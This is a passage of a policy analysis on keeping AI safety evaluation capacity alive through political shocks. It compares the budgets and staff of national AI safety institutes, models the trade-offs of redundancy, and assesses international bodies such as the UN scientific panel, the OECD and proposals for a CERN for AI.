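Staff are probably the hardest fixed cost to reduce. A body that tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control needs experts in each subject, and engineers who can run models at scale. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the British AI Security Institute's most critical asset, even though it pays less than private companies. The institute also needs many people who do no testing. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, an April 2026 plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the Japanese institute, reports that the British one had more than 200 staff in September 2025, of whom about 90 were specialists.

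Computing is also expensive, though some governments already own it. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. A country without a national supercomputer programme would have to buy or rent computing. Using commercial models on a large scale is expensive too. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for their models, and the government is spending £100 million on the lab, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

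Evaluation bodies that handle unreleased models, or know how to use them to break into computers, need secure facilities and vetted staff. Japan plans to use its security clearance system for this. Running several bodies adds risk as well as expense. If four bodies each have a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 3.9%.

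Test suites become outdated as models improve. The length of some cyber tasks that AI systems can complete without human direction doubles about every eight months, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. At that rate, the tasks would become 64 times as long over a four-year political term. An evaluation body therefore has to pay for new tests every year.

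Finally, a body needs enough standing for developers to give it access, and money does not buy this directly. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the British institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers have reasons to keep that group small, since each extra tester takes up their time and increases the risk of a leak. The Japanese institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, but its main terms cover sharing information about evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing trends in AI, and fall well short of promising early access.

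A body without that standing can still test models with public weights. The AI Security Institute found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Such tests come too late to influence the release of the leading models, but a government can learn from them what anyone who downloads a public model will soon be able to do.

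### Budgets, staff and output

The British institute receives £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). The American body's $10 million is about one ninth of that, though ABC News puts it at about one eighth. The gap will probably widen, because the Treasury has promised the British institute another £120 million, which would raise its yearly budget by almost half if spread over four years. OpenAI and others have asked American policymakers for more money for the American body.

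Official comparisons seldom cover more than a few countries. Japan's Cabinet Office gave staff and budget figures only for Britain, the United States and Japan. It grouped Singapore, Canada and South Korea as relying on open-source tools and the research community, and described the EU and France as working through law and market rules. Several of the evaluation bodies are part of a university or research agency, so their own spending is hard to isolate.

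| Body | Resources | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised; over 200 staff in 2025 | Tests of more than 30 advanced models; published research; the testing software Inspect |
| United States | Up to $10 million for 2026; about 30 staff in 2024, with a target of 80 | Pre-release tests with Britain; evaluations of Chinese models; publication now halted |
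| Japan | ¥380 million from the 2024 extra budget and ¥8.8 billion from the next; 31 staff, some of them part-time | Guides for companies, an open-source testing tool, work on standards |
| European Union | Office within the Commission; one think tank wants at least 160 people on general-purpose models by 2030 | Enforcement of the AI Act; took part in the third joint test |
| Canada | C$50 million pledged in 2024 | Research fund with Britain; no documented model runs in joint tests |
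| Singapore | Centre at a university | Co-led the third joint test |
| South Korea | Institute within a state research body | Took part in the third joint test |
| France | Programme of two public research institutions | Took part in the third joint test |

The British institute leads the others at least as clearly in output as in funding. DSIT (2026), the science ministry that houses it, reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. But these figures don't show how much each extra pound buys, because the institute has had better access than most of the others as well as more money.

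### What the smaller bodies have produced

Japan has examined the problem of a small institute in unusual detail. The ¥380 million budget in the table is about $2.5 million at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, a quarter of the American budget. Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists many products for the year. Staff revised their guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also published a catalogue of known attacks on AI and guides to responding to AI incidents and to data quality. In September 2025 the institute released a testing tool with its source code and data. Its standards staff served as secretaries in the international committee on AI standards.

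Japan's Cabinet Office was much less impressed with the country's AI Safety Institute, concluding that it produced only guides for companies because it lacked staff and money. The institute could not build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations, and it did not look for hidden backdoors in models. Outside companies, including NEC, had developed the tool released under its name, and a national research institute had similarly developed a dataset for checking Japanese-language models. Japan's economy ministry, in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), also blamed weak staffing and funding.

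The American body had about as many staff as the Japanese one in 2024, but it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release that year. It had a larger budget and its government's standing with American developers, and it worked jointly with the British body. So 30 people can do some frontier testing if they have strong partners and good access, but may not manage any without them.

The minimum efficient scale of an evaluation body depends on the task. Guidance and standards need only a few experts, and a small team with borrowed software can test models that are already public. Testing unreleased models across several dangerous subjects requires a much larger body. This is the most important capacity to preserve when hedging against political risk, because the British institute does most of the testing that happens outside the companies and the United States.

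### Splitting one budget

Suppose a funder divides a budget of 100 equally among n bodies, each with fixed costs of 20. The rest pays for testing, so total capacity is 100 − 20n. Each country has a 20% chance of losing its body during a political cycle. The table compares independent risks with the common-shock model, in which there is a 10% chance of a shock that removes every body at once, and each body also has a separate 11.1% risk of being lost.

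| Bodies | Total capacity | Capacity of each | Expected capacity after the cycle | Chance of losing every body, independent risks | Chance with a common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 48 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 40 | 13 | 32 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Adding a second body reduces total capacity by a quarter. It lowers the chance of losing everything by 16 percentage points if risks are independent and by nearly 9 with the common shock. Adding a third body reduces the remaining capacity by a third, and the corresponding figures are only 3 points and 1 point.

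Whether the second is worth its price depends on how much the funder values having any working body left. Call that value W, measured in units of capacity and counted on top of the testing the bodies do. Each extra body with fixed cost F reduces expected capacity by 0.8F, because a unit of capacity has an 80% chance of surviving. It adds W multiplied by the fall in the chance of total loss. Setting the two equal gives the highest fixed cost at which each extra body is worthwhile:

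- **Second body:** F below W/5 if risks are independent, or W/9 with the common shock.
- **Third body:** F below W/25 if risks are independent, or W/81 with the common shock.

If the funder thinks keeping at least one body is worth twice the whole budget, W is 200. The best number of bodies then varies with the fixed cost as follows.

| Fixed cost per body | Capacity with 1, 2 or 3 bodies | Best number, independent risks | Best number, common shock |
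|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98, 96, 94 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 95, 90, 85 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 90, 80, 70 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 80, 60, 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 70, 40, 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 45 | 55, 10, none | 1 | 1 |

Two bodies are the best choice over a wide range of fixed costs. Three are worthwhile only when fixed costs are very low, or when they are fairly low and the risks are independent.

It is hard to say where real bodies fall in this table. The British and American budgets total about $99 million a year, so one unit in the model is roughly $1 million. The American body does some frontier testing on a total budget of 10 units, so its fixed costs must be lower than that, although it saves money by relying on partners and its parent agency. A higher estimate comes from Japan, where the ruling party proposed in December 2025 that the country's institute grow to 60 people as a first step, with the British body as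 its benchmark. At the British cost of roughly $440,000 per member of staff, 60 people would cost about $27 million. If a body needed that much before it could do useful testing, a second one would be worthwhile with independent risks, but not with the common shock.

In the model, any surviving body is also equally useful, whatever its size. Suppose that testing a frontier model thoroughly takes a capacity of 25. Two bodies with 30 each could both do it. Adding a third, leaving each with 13, would lower the chance that every body closes, but none of the three could do the testing.

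### Unequal bodies and separate budgets

The funder can split the money unequally. With fixed costs of 20 each, two bodies have a total capacity of 60 however the funder divides the budget, and the chance of losing both is also the same. Giving one body 65 and the other 35 leaves capacities of 45 and 15. If thorough testing takes a capacity of 40, the larger body can do it, with the smaller one in reserve, whereas neither body could do it under an equal split.

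A small evaluation body is useful as a reserve only if it can grow in time. In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked for an institute of about 200 people, similar in size to Britain's. The plan released the following April set targets of 60 people within about a year and 100 by the 2028 fiscal year. Even with a prime minister's support, a small body could take most of a political term to grow enough to replace a large one. The reserve should therefore start close to the size it would need in an emergency.

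Governments also pay for their institutes from separate budgets, whereas an international fund or a charity would divide a common one. If Japan had not spent ¥8.8 billion on its institute's work, the money would not have gone to the institute in London. On this view, a national body adds to the world's capacity as soon as its budget exceeds its fixed costs, and it provides a hedge against political risk at almost no cost to other countries. This is the best answer to the complaint that having several institutes is wasteful.

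Staffing several bodies is difficult because there are few experienced evaluators and they can move between countries. A specialist hired in Tokyo may have left the institute in London. More institutes competing for the same people would raise salaries at all of them, and Japan's ruling party has already asked that the country's institute be allowed to pay more than the civil service. Some new staff will be people who would not have worked abroad, but others will need years of training. Japan's plan also relies on 13 officials on loan from ministries for one or two years each, so some of the training would have to start again with every rotation.

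### Sharing tools and tests

Shared software reduces fixed costs. National institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, and so do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. DSIT describes it as an international reference point, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect it to lower costs for new testing companies. In the model, if shared tools cut each body's fixed cost from 20 to 10, two bodies would have a combined capacity of 80, the same as a single body with fixed costs of 20.

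Halving the fixed cost is optimistic, because software is only one part of it. Inspect does not supply biologists, secure rooms or early access to a model. A government also can't publish its most sensitive test questions, such as those on making weapons, so other bodies have to write their own or get them by agreement.

Shared tools also carry a risk, because if the software scores some answers wrongly, every body that uses it may reach the same wrong conclusion. Japan's open-source tool offers some protection, since two bodies that each test the same model with both tools might notice a difference. The second tool therefore has some value, even though a budget officer might see it as waste.

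Joint testing exercises let one institute design a test that several use, and they show where methods give different results. Japan's Cabinet Office credits the Japanese institute with leading the network's joint-testing track. But Adan and colleagues found that members differ in how much testing they do themselves, and that some have no documented model runs. An institute that only attends the meetings and reads the results learns the method but gets no practice using it. As a hedge, an exercise is most useful if every participant runs the models, even though this costs more than leaving it to the lead institutes.

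Coordinating several bodies takes extra work. Ten members form 45 possible pairs, each with its own confidentiality rules and contact people. Institutes also fit into their governments differently, and the Japan AI Safety Institute says that "these differences make coordination even more difficult". For example, Britain combines policy and technical decisions in one ministry, while in Japan several ministries direct the institute.

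Governments can also share the cost of research without building new bodies. In July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about ¥3 billion (some £15 million) for outside researchers working on how to keep AI systems in line with human values and under control. This lets Canada take part in the research without first building a large laboratory. If either institute closed, researchers who already had grants could continue for a while, but they could not take over its testing.

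### Specialists and backups

Dividing the work by subject saves more money. One institute could test for cyberattack risks and another for biological risks, so neither would need experts in both. But this weakens the hedge against political risk, because neither institute could readily take over the other's work if it were shut down.

Suppose a body's fixed cost of 20 consists of 10 for general needs and 5 for each of two subjects. A body that covers one subject then has a fixed cost of 15. The budget is still 100, and each body still has a 20% risk.

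| Arrangement | Total capacity | Chance of losing at least one subject, independent risks | Chance with a common shock | Chance of losing both subjects, independent or common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body covers both subjects | 80 | 20% | 20% | 20% or 20% |
| Two bodies each cover both | 60 | 4% | 11.1% | 4% or 11.1% |
| Two specialists cover one each | 70 | 36% | 28.9% | 4% or 11.1% |

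The two specialists have 10 more units of capacity than two bodies that each cover both subjects, and are just as likely to keep at least one subject covered. But each subject depends on a single government, so the chance of losing at least one is higher than if a single body did everything. With four specialists and independent risks, that chance would be 59%. A common shock lowers the specialists' figure only because their losses coincide more often.

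The 10 units that specialisation saves are the cost of a second team in each subject, so no arrangement can save all of that money and keep a full backup. Partial backups may be affordable. Each specialist could keep two or three people who know the other's field, rerun a sample of the other's tests every year and hold copies of its code and data. If one body closed, the other would then need months instead of years to rebuild its work. Exchanging staff would also help if people on loan were willing to stay after their own institute closed.

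Governments could assign each of the less urgent subjects to a single body and have several bodies cover those in which a short gap could be disastrous. If a body that studies AI's effects on jobs shuts for a year, the others can catch up later. But if testing of whether models help people build biological weapons stops, the first model that makes this much easier could be released during that gap.

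Britain is dividing the work among several bodies at home. Its October package funds the AI Biosecurity Lab and a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and it gives the institute extra money. This may improve the work and protects against bad management in any one body, but it does little to protect against a change of government, because all three would answer to the same ministers.

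### Other reasons to have more than one

A second body is useful even if no institute ever closes, because it can catch the first one's errors. This was part of Landau's case for redundancy. A test can miss one of a model's abilities, for example because the testers gave the model poor instructions. If a second team gets a higher score on the same model, the first result was too low.

More teams searching for weaknesses also find more of them. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in March 2026 that the institute's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities in models. If two teams working independently each find 60% of the serious flaws in a model, together they find 84%. The gain is smaller if both use the same methods, because they will find many of the same flaws. This is a reason to keep some variety among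 institutes even where a single standard test would be cheaper.

Some evaluation work needs local knowledge. Japan plans to start with the safety of output in Japanese, then move on to tests for healthcare, robotics, finance and education. An institute in London has less reason to check whether a model gives dangerous answers in Japanese. Ministers may also trust their own officials' judgement more than a foreign institute's, especially when the findings would justify a difficult decision such as restricting a popular product.

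A government needs its own trained staff to use foreign results. Someone has to read another institute's evaluation, judge whether it applies at home and explain it to ministers, and few officials can do this without having run tests themselves. A team of ten or twenty might be enough, far fewer than the 200 Japan wants. It would be a good start for a larger team if the government later decided to build one, though it would not be a substitute for the British institute.

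## International organisations as homes for AI safety science

Instead of funding several evaluation bodies, countries can protect one so that no single government can redirect it. A national law can protect an institute from ministers, but the legislature can repeal that law. An international organisation answers to many governments, and a country that turns against it can leave but cannot close it.

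If one member country changes course, an international organisation loses that country's money and cooperation, whereas a national institute can be lost entirely when its government changes course. This protection fails when most member countries change course together, and spreading national institutes across countries fails in the same situation.

### Five devices

A body founded by treaty is hard to redirect, because changing its tasks usually takes the agreement of most or all members. Many treaties also require members to give notice before leaving, and the notice period can last longer than the government that gave notice. President Trump told the World Health Organization (WHO) in July 2020 that the United States would leave in a year. President Biden cancelled the departure when he took office the next January.

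Assessed contributions are dues that each member owes under a formula based mainly on the size of its economy. They are harder to refuse than voluntary contributions, which governments can stop at any time or tie to projects they like. But the penalty for not paying dues can be slow. A UN member loses its General Assembly vote only when its arrears reach two full years of dues, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

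Three other rules protect people and findings. Fixed terms make it harder to dismiss a leader who publishes something unwelcome. Independent scientists serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from the governments that nominated them. Governments cannot delay or soften a text if the body can publish it without their approval.

| Device | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | OECD's AI work | Network of institutes |
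|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty basis | No; a summit mandate and a British commission | No; a General Assembly resolution | Yes, for the organisation as a whole | No |
| Assessed contributions | No | No dues of its own; existing UN resources and donations | Yes, for the core budget | No; members pay their own staff |
| Fixed terms | No; one chair for both editions so far | Three years for all 40 members | Five years for the secretary-general | No; Britain coordinates |
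| Independent scientists | Yes | Yes | Only as advisers | No; mostly government staff |
| Publication without government approval | Yes | Yes | Partly; members approve committee reports | No |

The OECD has the legal and financial devices, and the UN panel has the scientific ones. None of the four has them all.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared account of the science of advanced AI. The British government commissioned the report, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired both editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second with guidance from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content.

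The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to support the final version, which still came out in February 2026.

A British withdrawal would do more damage because the secretariat is split between the UK AI Security Institute, which British ministers can redirect, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

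### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and set its rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The 40 members must disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two can share a nationality, and none can work for the UN. They must produce an annual assessment of existing research, limited to non-military uses of AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

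The panel's first test came in February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint its members. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, took their seats despite their government's vote. The US government could still refuse to cooperate with the panel, and the Inquirer reported an American official as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies".

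Ukraine, which abstained, raised a different concern, with its representative saying that the Russian nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Serving in a personal capacity does not remove the pressure such links can create, especially for a scientist who has to go home afterwards.

The panel may not last as long as its members' terms, because a review that begins in 2027 lets the Assembly decide whether to continue it. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029 instead of being staggered, so a single decision could replace the entire membership.

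### The OECD and the network

The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies. It adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 and updated them in 2024, runs a database of AI incidents, and collects reports from developers on how they manage risk, but none of this binds companies. It also supplied research for the second International AI Safety Report's scenarios of how AI might develop by 2030.

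The OECD works by consensus, so one member can block a decision. The United States also pays nearly a fifth of the core budget. A member can therefore cause more problems by staying than by leaving. In January 2025 Trump declared that a global minimum tax deal negotiated at the OECD had no force in the United States. A year later, the countries in the deal agreed to exempt American multinationals from two of its main taxes.

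The network of safety institutes has even less protection, because it does not exist apart from its members. The members rejected a new name in early 2025, but that December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute was still using the new name after a later meeting in Seoul.

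The United States chaired the network at its launch in 2024, and Britain now coordinates it. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still listed the United States among the network's ten members. The change of leadership has therefore kept the network going, but it can do only what its members' governments allow.

### What happened when the United States left

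The WHO has a treaty, mandatory member dues and a director-general with a fixed term. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw for the second time, and this time no election came before the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been the largest donor, giving about $1.3 billion in 2022–23. It did not pay about $260 million of its dues for 2024–25, although it was legally obliged to. The remaining members cut the budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

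The World Health Organization still has its mandate and nearly all its members. But about two weeks after Trump ordered the United States to withdraw, Argentina announced that it would leave too, so one exit can encourage another.

On 7 January 2026 Trump directed the United States to leave 66 more bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them all. For the UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The White House justified the withdrawals in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) by saying that the bodies worked against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty.

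Neither the AI panel nor the OECD is on the withdrawal list. But the UN University is, and it lent the panel three people to help with editing and drafting, so the withdrawals could affect the panel indirectly. Trump's review of other organisations was still under way when he signed the memorandum.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the closest precedent for a scientific panel on AI. It relies on voluntary contributions, and the United States gave about $2 million a year until the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017. President Macron of France promised that Europe would cover the gap. In February 2025 the second Trump administration kept American officials away from a planning meeting and cancelled a NASA contract that supported one of the panel's three working groups. An alliance of American universities and a scientific society then nominated American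 authors in the government's place.

Other donors could replace $2 million, but nobody replaced the WHO's lost income. A panel of unpaid scientists who assess published research is cheap to rescue, while a testing laboratory with computers, secure rooms and hundreds of staff would be closer to the WHO's position. This suggests that international organisations are best at protecting the cheapest parts of safety capacity from political risks.

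The cancelled NASA contract also shows that a host government can hurt an international project without withdrawing from it. The International AI Safety Report faces the same risk because of the British institute's role in it.

### Why states leave, and why some bodies stop working

In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, when other states had already left, and when the organisation had fewer democratic members. Nationalism in the departing country was not the main cause.

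Contagion means that exits are correlated, so an organisation can lose several payers in quick succession. The effect of diverging preferences suggests an AI body that included both the United States and China would be under strain from the start. The study predates Trump's 2026 memorandum, which alone covered 66 bodies, although many are UN offices that would not count as separate organisations.

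International organisations can survive without achieving much. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) found that, of the international economic organisations it examined, about 52% were working, 10% were dead and 38% were "zombies", which kept their offices and meetings but made little progress on their goals. Organisations did better when they could attract talented staff and had some freedom to set policy.

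An AI body would struggle to meet the first of those conditions because experienced evaluators are scarce. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum that receives the scientific panel's reports, already has some features of a zombie organisation. It meets once a year for up to two days and has no regulatory powers. It held its first full session in July 2026, so it is too early to judge whether it is one.

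### Funding from a few members

An international body that depends on a few funders has the same weakness as a national one. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanked four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. Under the resolution that created the panel, the UN is to support it "within existing resources".

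Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel did not disclose the amounts or conditions of donors' contributions, or its members' individual interests. They did not claim that donors had influenced the findings. Dignum, who served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, is not opposed to it.

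Suppose a body fails if it loses more than half its income in a political cycle, and each payer has a 20% chance of stopping its payments. The table compares a model in which these risks are independent with the earlier common-shock model, which includes a 10% chance that all payers stop together.

| Source of income | Chance of failure, independent risks | Chance with a common shock |
|---|---|---|
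| One government | 20% | 20% |
| Three equal payers | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Ten equal payers | 0.6% | 10.0% |
| Ten payers, one of which gives over half | 20% | 20% |

Having more funders helps an international organisation a lot if their politics are independent, but not if one funder dominates. Germany, Japan and Spain are all American allies, so they are exposed to some of the same shocks, though the panel's small budget makes it easier to replace a donor that leaves.

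One reply is to pool the money, as Tucker and colleagues propose, so that no country's donation is tied to a particular piece of work. A cap on each member's share would prevent one country from providing most of the money. An endowment would go further, because a government cannot take back what it has already given. At a 4% annual return, a panel that costs $5 million a year would need $125 million up front. A body with the British institute's budget would need more than $2.2 billion, and no government has offered close to that much for an international body.

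### Whether agreement softens the findings

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so each can try to weaken the wording. Neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report has this rule, so this common objection to intergovernmental science does not apply directly to them.

Experts can soften their own findings, though. The UN panel presented its report as a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in full. Tucker and colleagues object that the report played down disagreements, which the panel's task includes documenting. In February, Britain had asked the panel to publish its method for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for such a method, with published minority positions and a stated degree of confidence in each finding.

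Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, thinks the panel will be useful only if it balances independence and expertise with political legitimacy. Defenders of government approval argue that it commits governments to the science, but the climate precedent weakens their case. American governments approved IPCC summaries for decades, and Trump ordered a withdrawal anyway. An AI panel that gave governments a veto might therefore have to soften its findings without securing their continued support.

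The two AI reports are also a weaker check on each other than they seem. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report repeatedly. If that report is wrong about a risk, the UN panel could easily repeat the mistake.

### Access to models

The most serious objection is that these bodies cannot run their own tests. The UN panel's mandate covers "existing research", and the International AI Safety Report is also a synthesis, so both depend on results that developers, national institutes and academics choose to publish. The UN panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's claims about AI's abilities rely heavily on the same kind of evidence. When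 the American institute stopped publishing in 2026, every international body that drew on its work lost a source.

Assessing evidence is valuable by itself. The UN panel wrote that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A panel insulated from national politics can explain test results to ministers in these countries even if a national institute closes.

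An international body could also seek its own access to models. It would need American developers to cooperate, and the American government too if the government restricted those models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold back models from the British institute, and it could have made the same request about a laboratory in Geneva. An organisation with 100 member states might have more bargaining power than Britain alone, but it might also have more people who could leak a dangerous model and more governments that Washington distrusts. Chinese membership would add legitimacy but would probably make it harder to get access to American models.

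The UN panel is limited to non-military matters, which adds to the problem. As governments classify more of their testing, an open scientific panel can assess less.

### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for an international laboratory. Its founding treaty took effect in 1954, and its 25 member states pay dues according to national income. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ mainly in whether the laboratory would build advanced models or only study them.

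Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. They warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, and that those companies might refuse access for commercial or security reasons.

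A laboratory that built its own models would not have to ask companies for access to theirs. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations proposed a European-led laboratory of this kind, at a cost of €30–35 billion over its first three years, more than 100 times the British institute's yearly budget. It would still need advanced chips, which the United States can restrict. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited CERN as a model in February 2025 when she announced €20 billion for large AI computing centres, but their main purpose is to help European companies and researchers compete.

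A laboratory founded by treaty would give AI safety research the most protection from national politics, but it would also take the longest to set up. CERN took several years to get from the first proposals to a treaty in force, and many generations of AI models would be released during a similar delay now. National institutes would have to test them in the meantime.

### The proposals of November 2026

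On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that AI makers should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

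The summit's other participants wanted stronger institutions in poorer countries and shared regional pools of AI chips. These measures could let more countries run tests, but they would not create an insulated testing body soon.

Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. One route is the second Global Dialogue, in New York in 2027, whose chairs must consult governments on common priorities for AI governance. The United States opposed the UN panel, which only writes reports, and has even more reason to oppose a body that inspects its companies. Other countries could adopt a framework without the United States, but American law would not then require most of the leading developers to comply.

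The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, starts with developers. Those signing include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France and Canada, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

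The Call has none of the five devices, and a company can abandon it as easily as it signed. Unlike the UN panel, however, it includes a promise of access from two of the leading developers. An insulated body could use that promise if the companies let it do the testing, but the words "where appropriate" leave that decision to them.

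## Placing safety capacity in non-democratic or differently aligned states

The United States and its democratic allies share many of the political risks to AI safety work, and international organisations depend largely on the same governments for money or access to models. China, the Gulf states and Singapore have different political systems, and China is outside the American alliance altogether. Safety capacity in these countries might survive a shock that removed it elsewhere, but it might not be able to do the same work.

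### The portfolio case

In the earlier common-shock model, four countries that each have a 20% risk all lose their safety capacity in 10.0% of political cycles, and a fifth country exposed to the same shock does not lower that figure. Now suppose that the fifth country is an outsider that the shock cannot reach, but that its own politics give it a 40% chance of loss:

0.100 × 0.4 = 0.040, or 4.0%

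The outsider is twice as risky as any other host, yet adding it cuts the chance of total loss by 60%. Even an outsider with a 90% risk would reduce that chance to 9.0%, making it a better addition than a fifth exposed country.

This protection reduces the average capacity that survives. Five equal hosts with a 20% risk each keep 80% of the world's capacity on average, and replacing one of them with the outsider lowers that to 76%. The trade is worthwhile only for a funder who cares most about having at least one body left.

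The calculation also assumes that the outsider's body could replace the ones that closed. If a surviving body could do so with probability u, the chance of having no usable body is 10.0% × (1 − 0.6u).

| Fifth host | Chance of having no usable body |
|---|---|
| Another country exposed to the common shock | 10.0% |
| Outsider, u = 100% | 4.0% |
| Outsider, u = 50% | 7.0% |
| Outsider, u = 34% | 8.0% |
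| Outsider, u = 0 | 10.0% |

Three conditions determine u: the body can publish its findings, its researchers are allowed to contradict the state, and developers in other countries receive the results and act on them. If each independently has a 70% chance of holding, u is 34%. The formula does not account for the harm the body would do if the state used its work for surveillance, censorship or military purposes.

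For the second condition, the best comparison across countries is the Academic Freedom Index (2026), which is based on the judgements of 2,357 experts. At the end of 2025 it placed China and Saudi Arabia in the lowest tenth of countries and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the next tenth. Singapore and the United States were both between 30% and 40% from the bottom, and Britain and Japan were in the top half. The US score for universities' autonomy had fallen from 3.3 out of 4 in 2019 to 1.7. The index covers universities, so it is only a rough guide to government institutes, and countries with similar scores may not actually differ.

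### China

China is the only one of the four states that builds leading models without depending on American goodwill. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself the country's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA is a coalition of existing universities and research centres whose main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reported that in 2026 China still had no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

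Some of CnAISDA's members do run tests. The most active is CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reports that CAICT released full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. So Chinese testers can publish findings about technical faults in Chinese products.

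"Safety" often means something different in these tests, however. CAICT itself observed that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods, but that foreign ones emphasise frontier risks while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A 2025 national standard, for example, requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 risks. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

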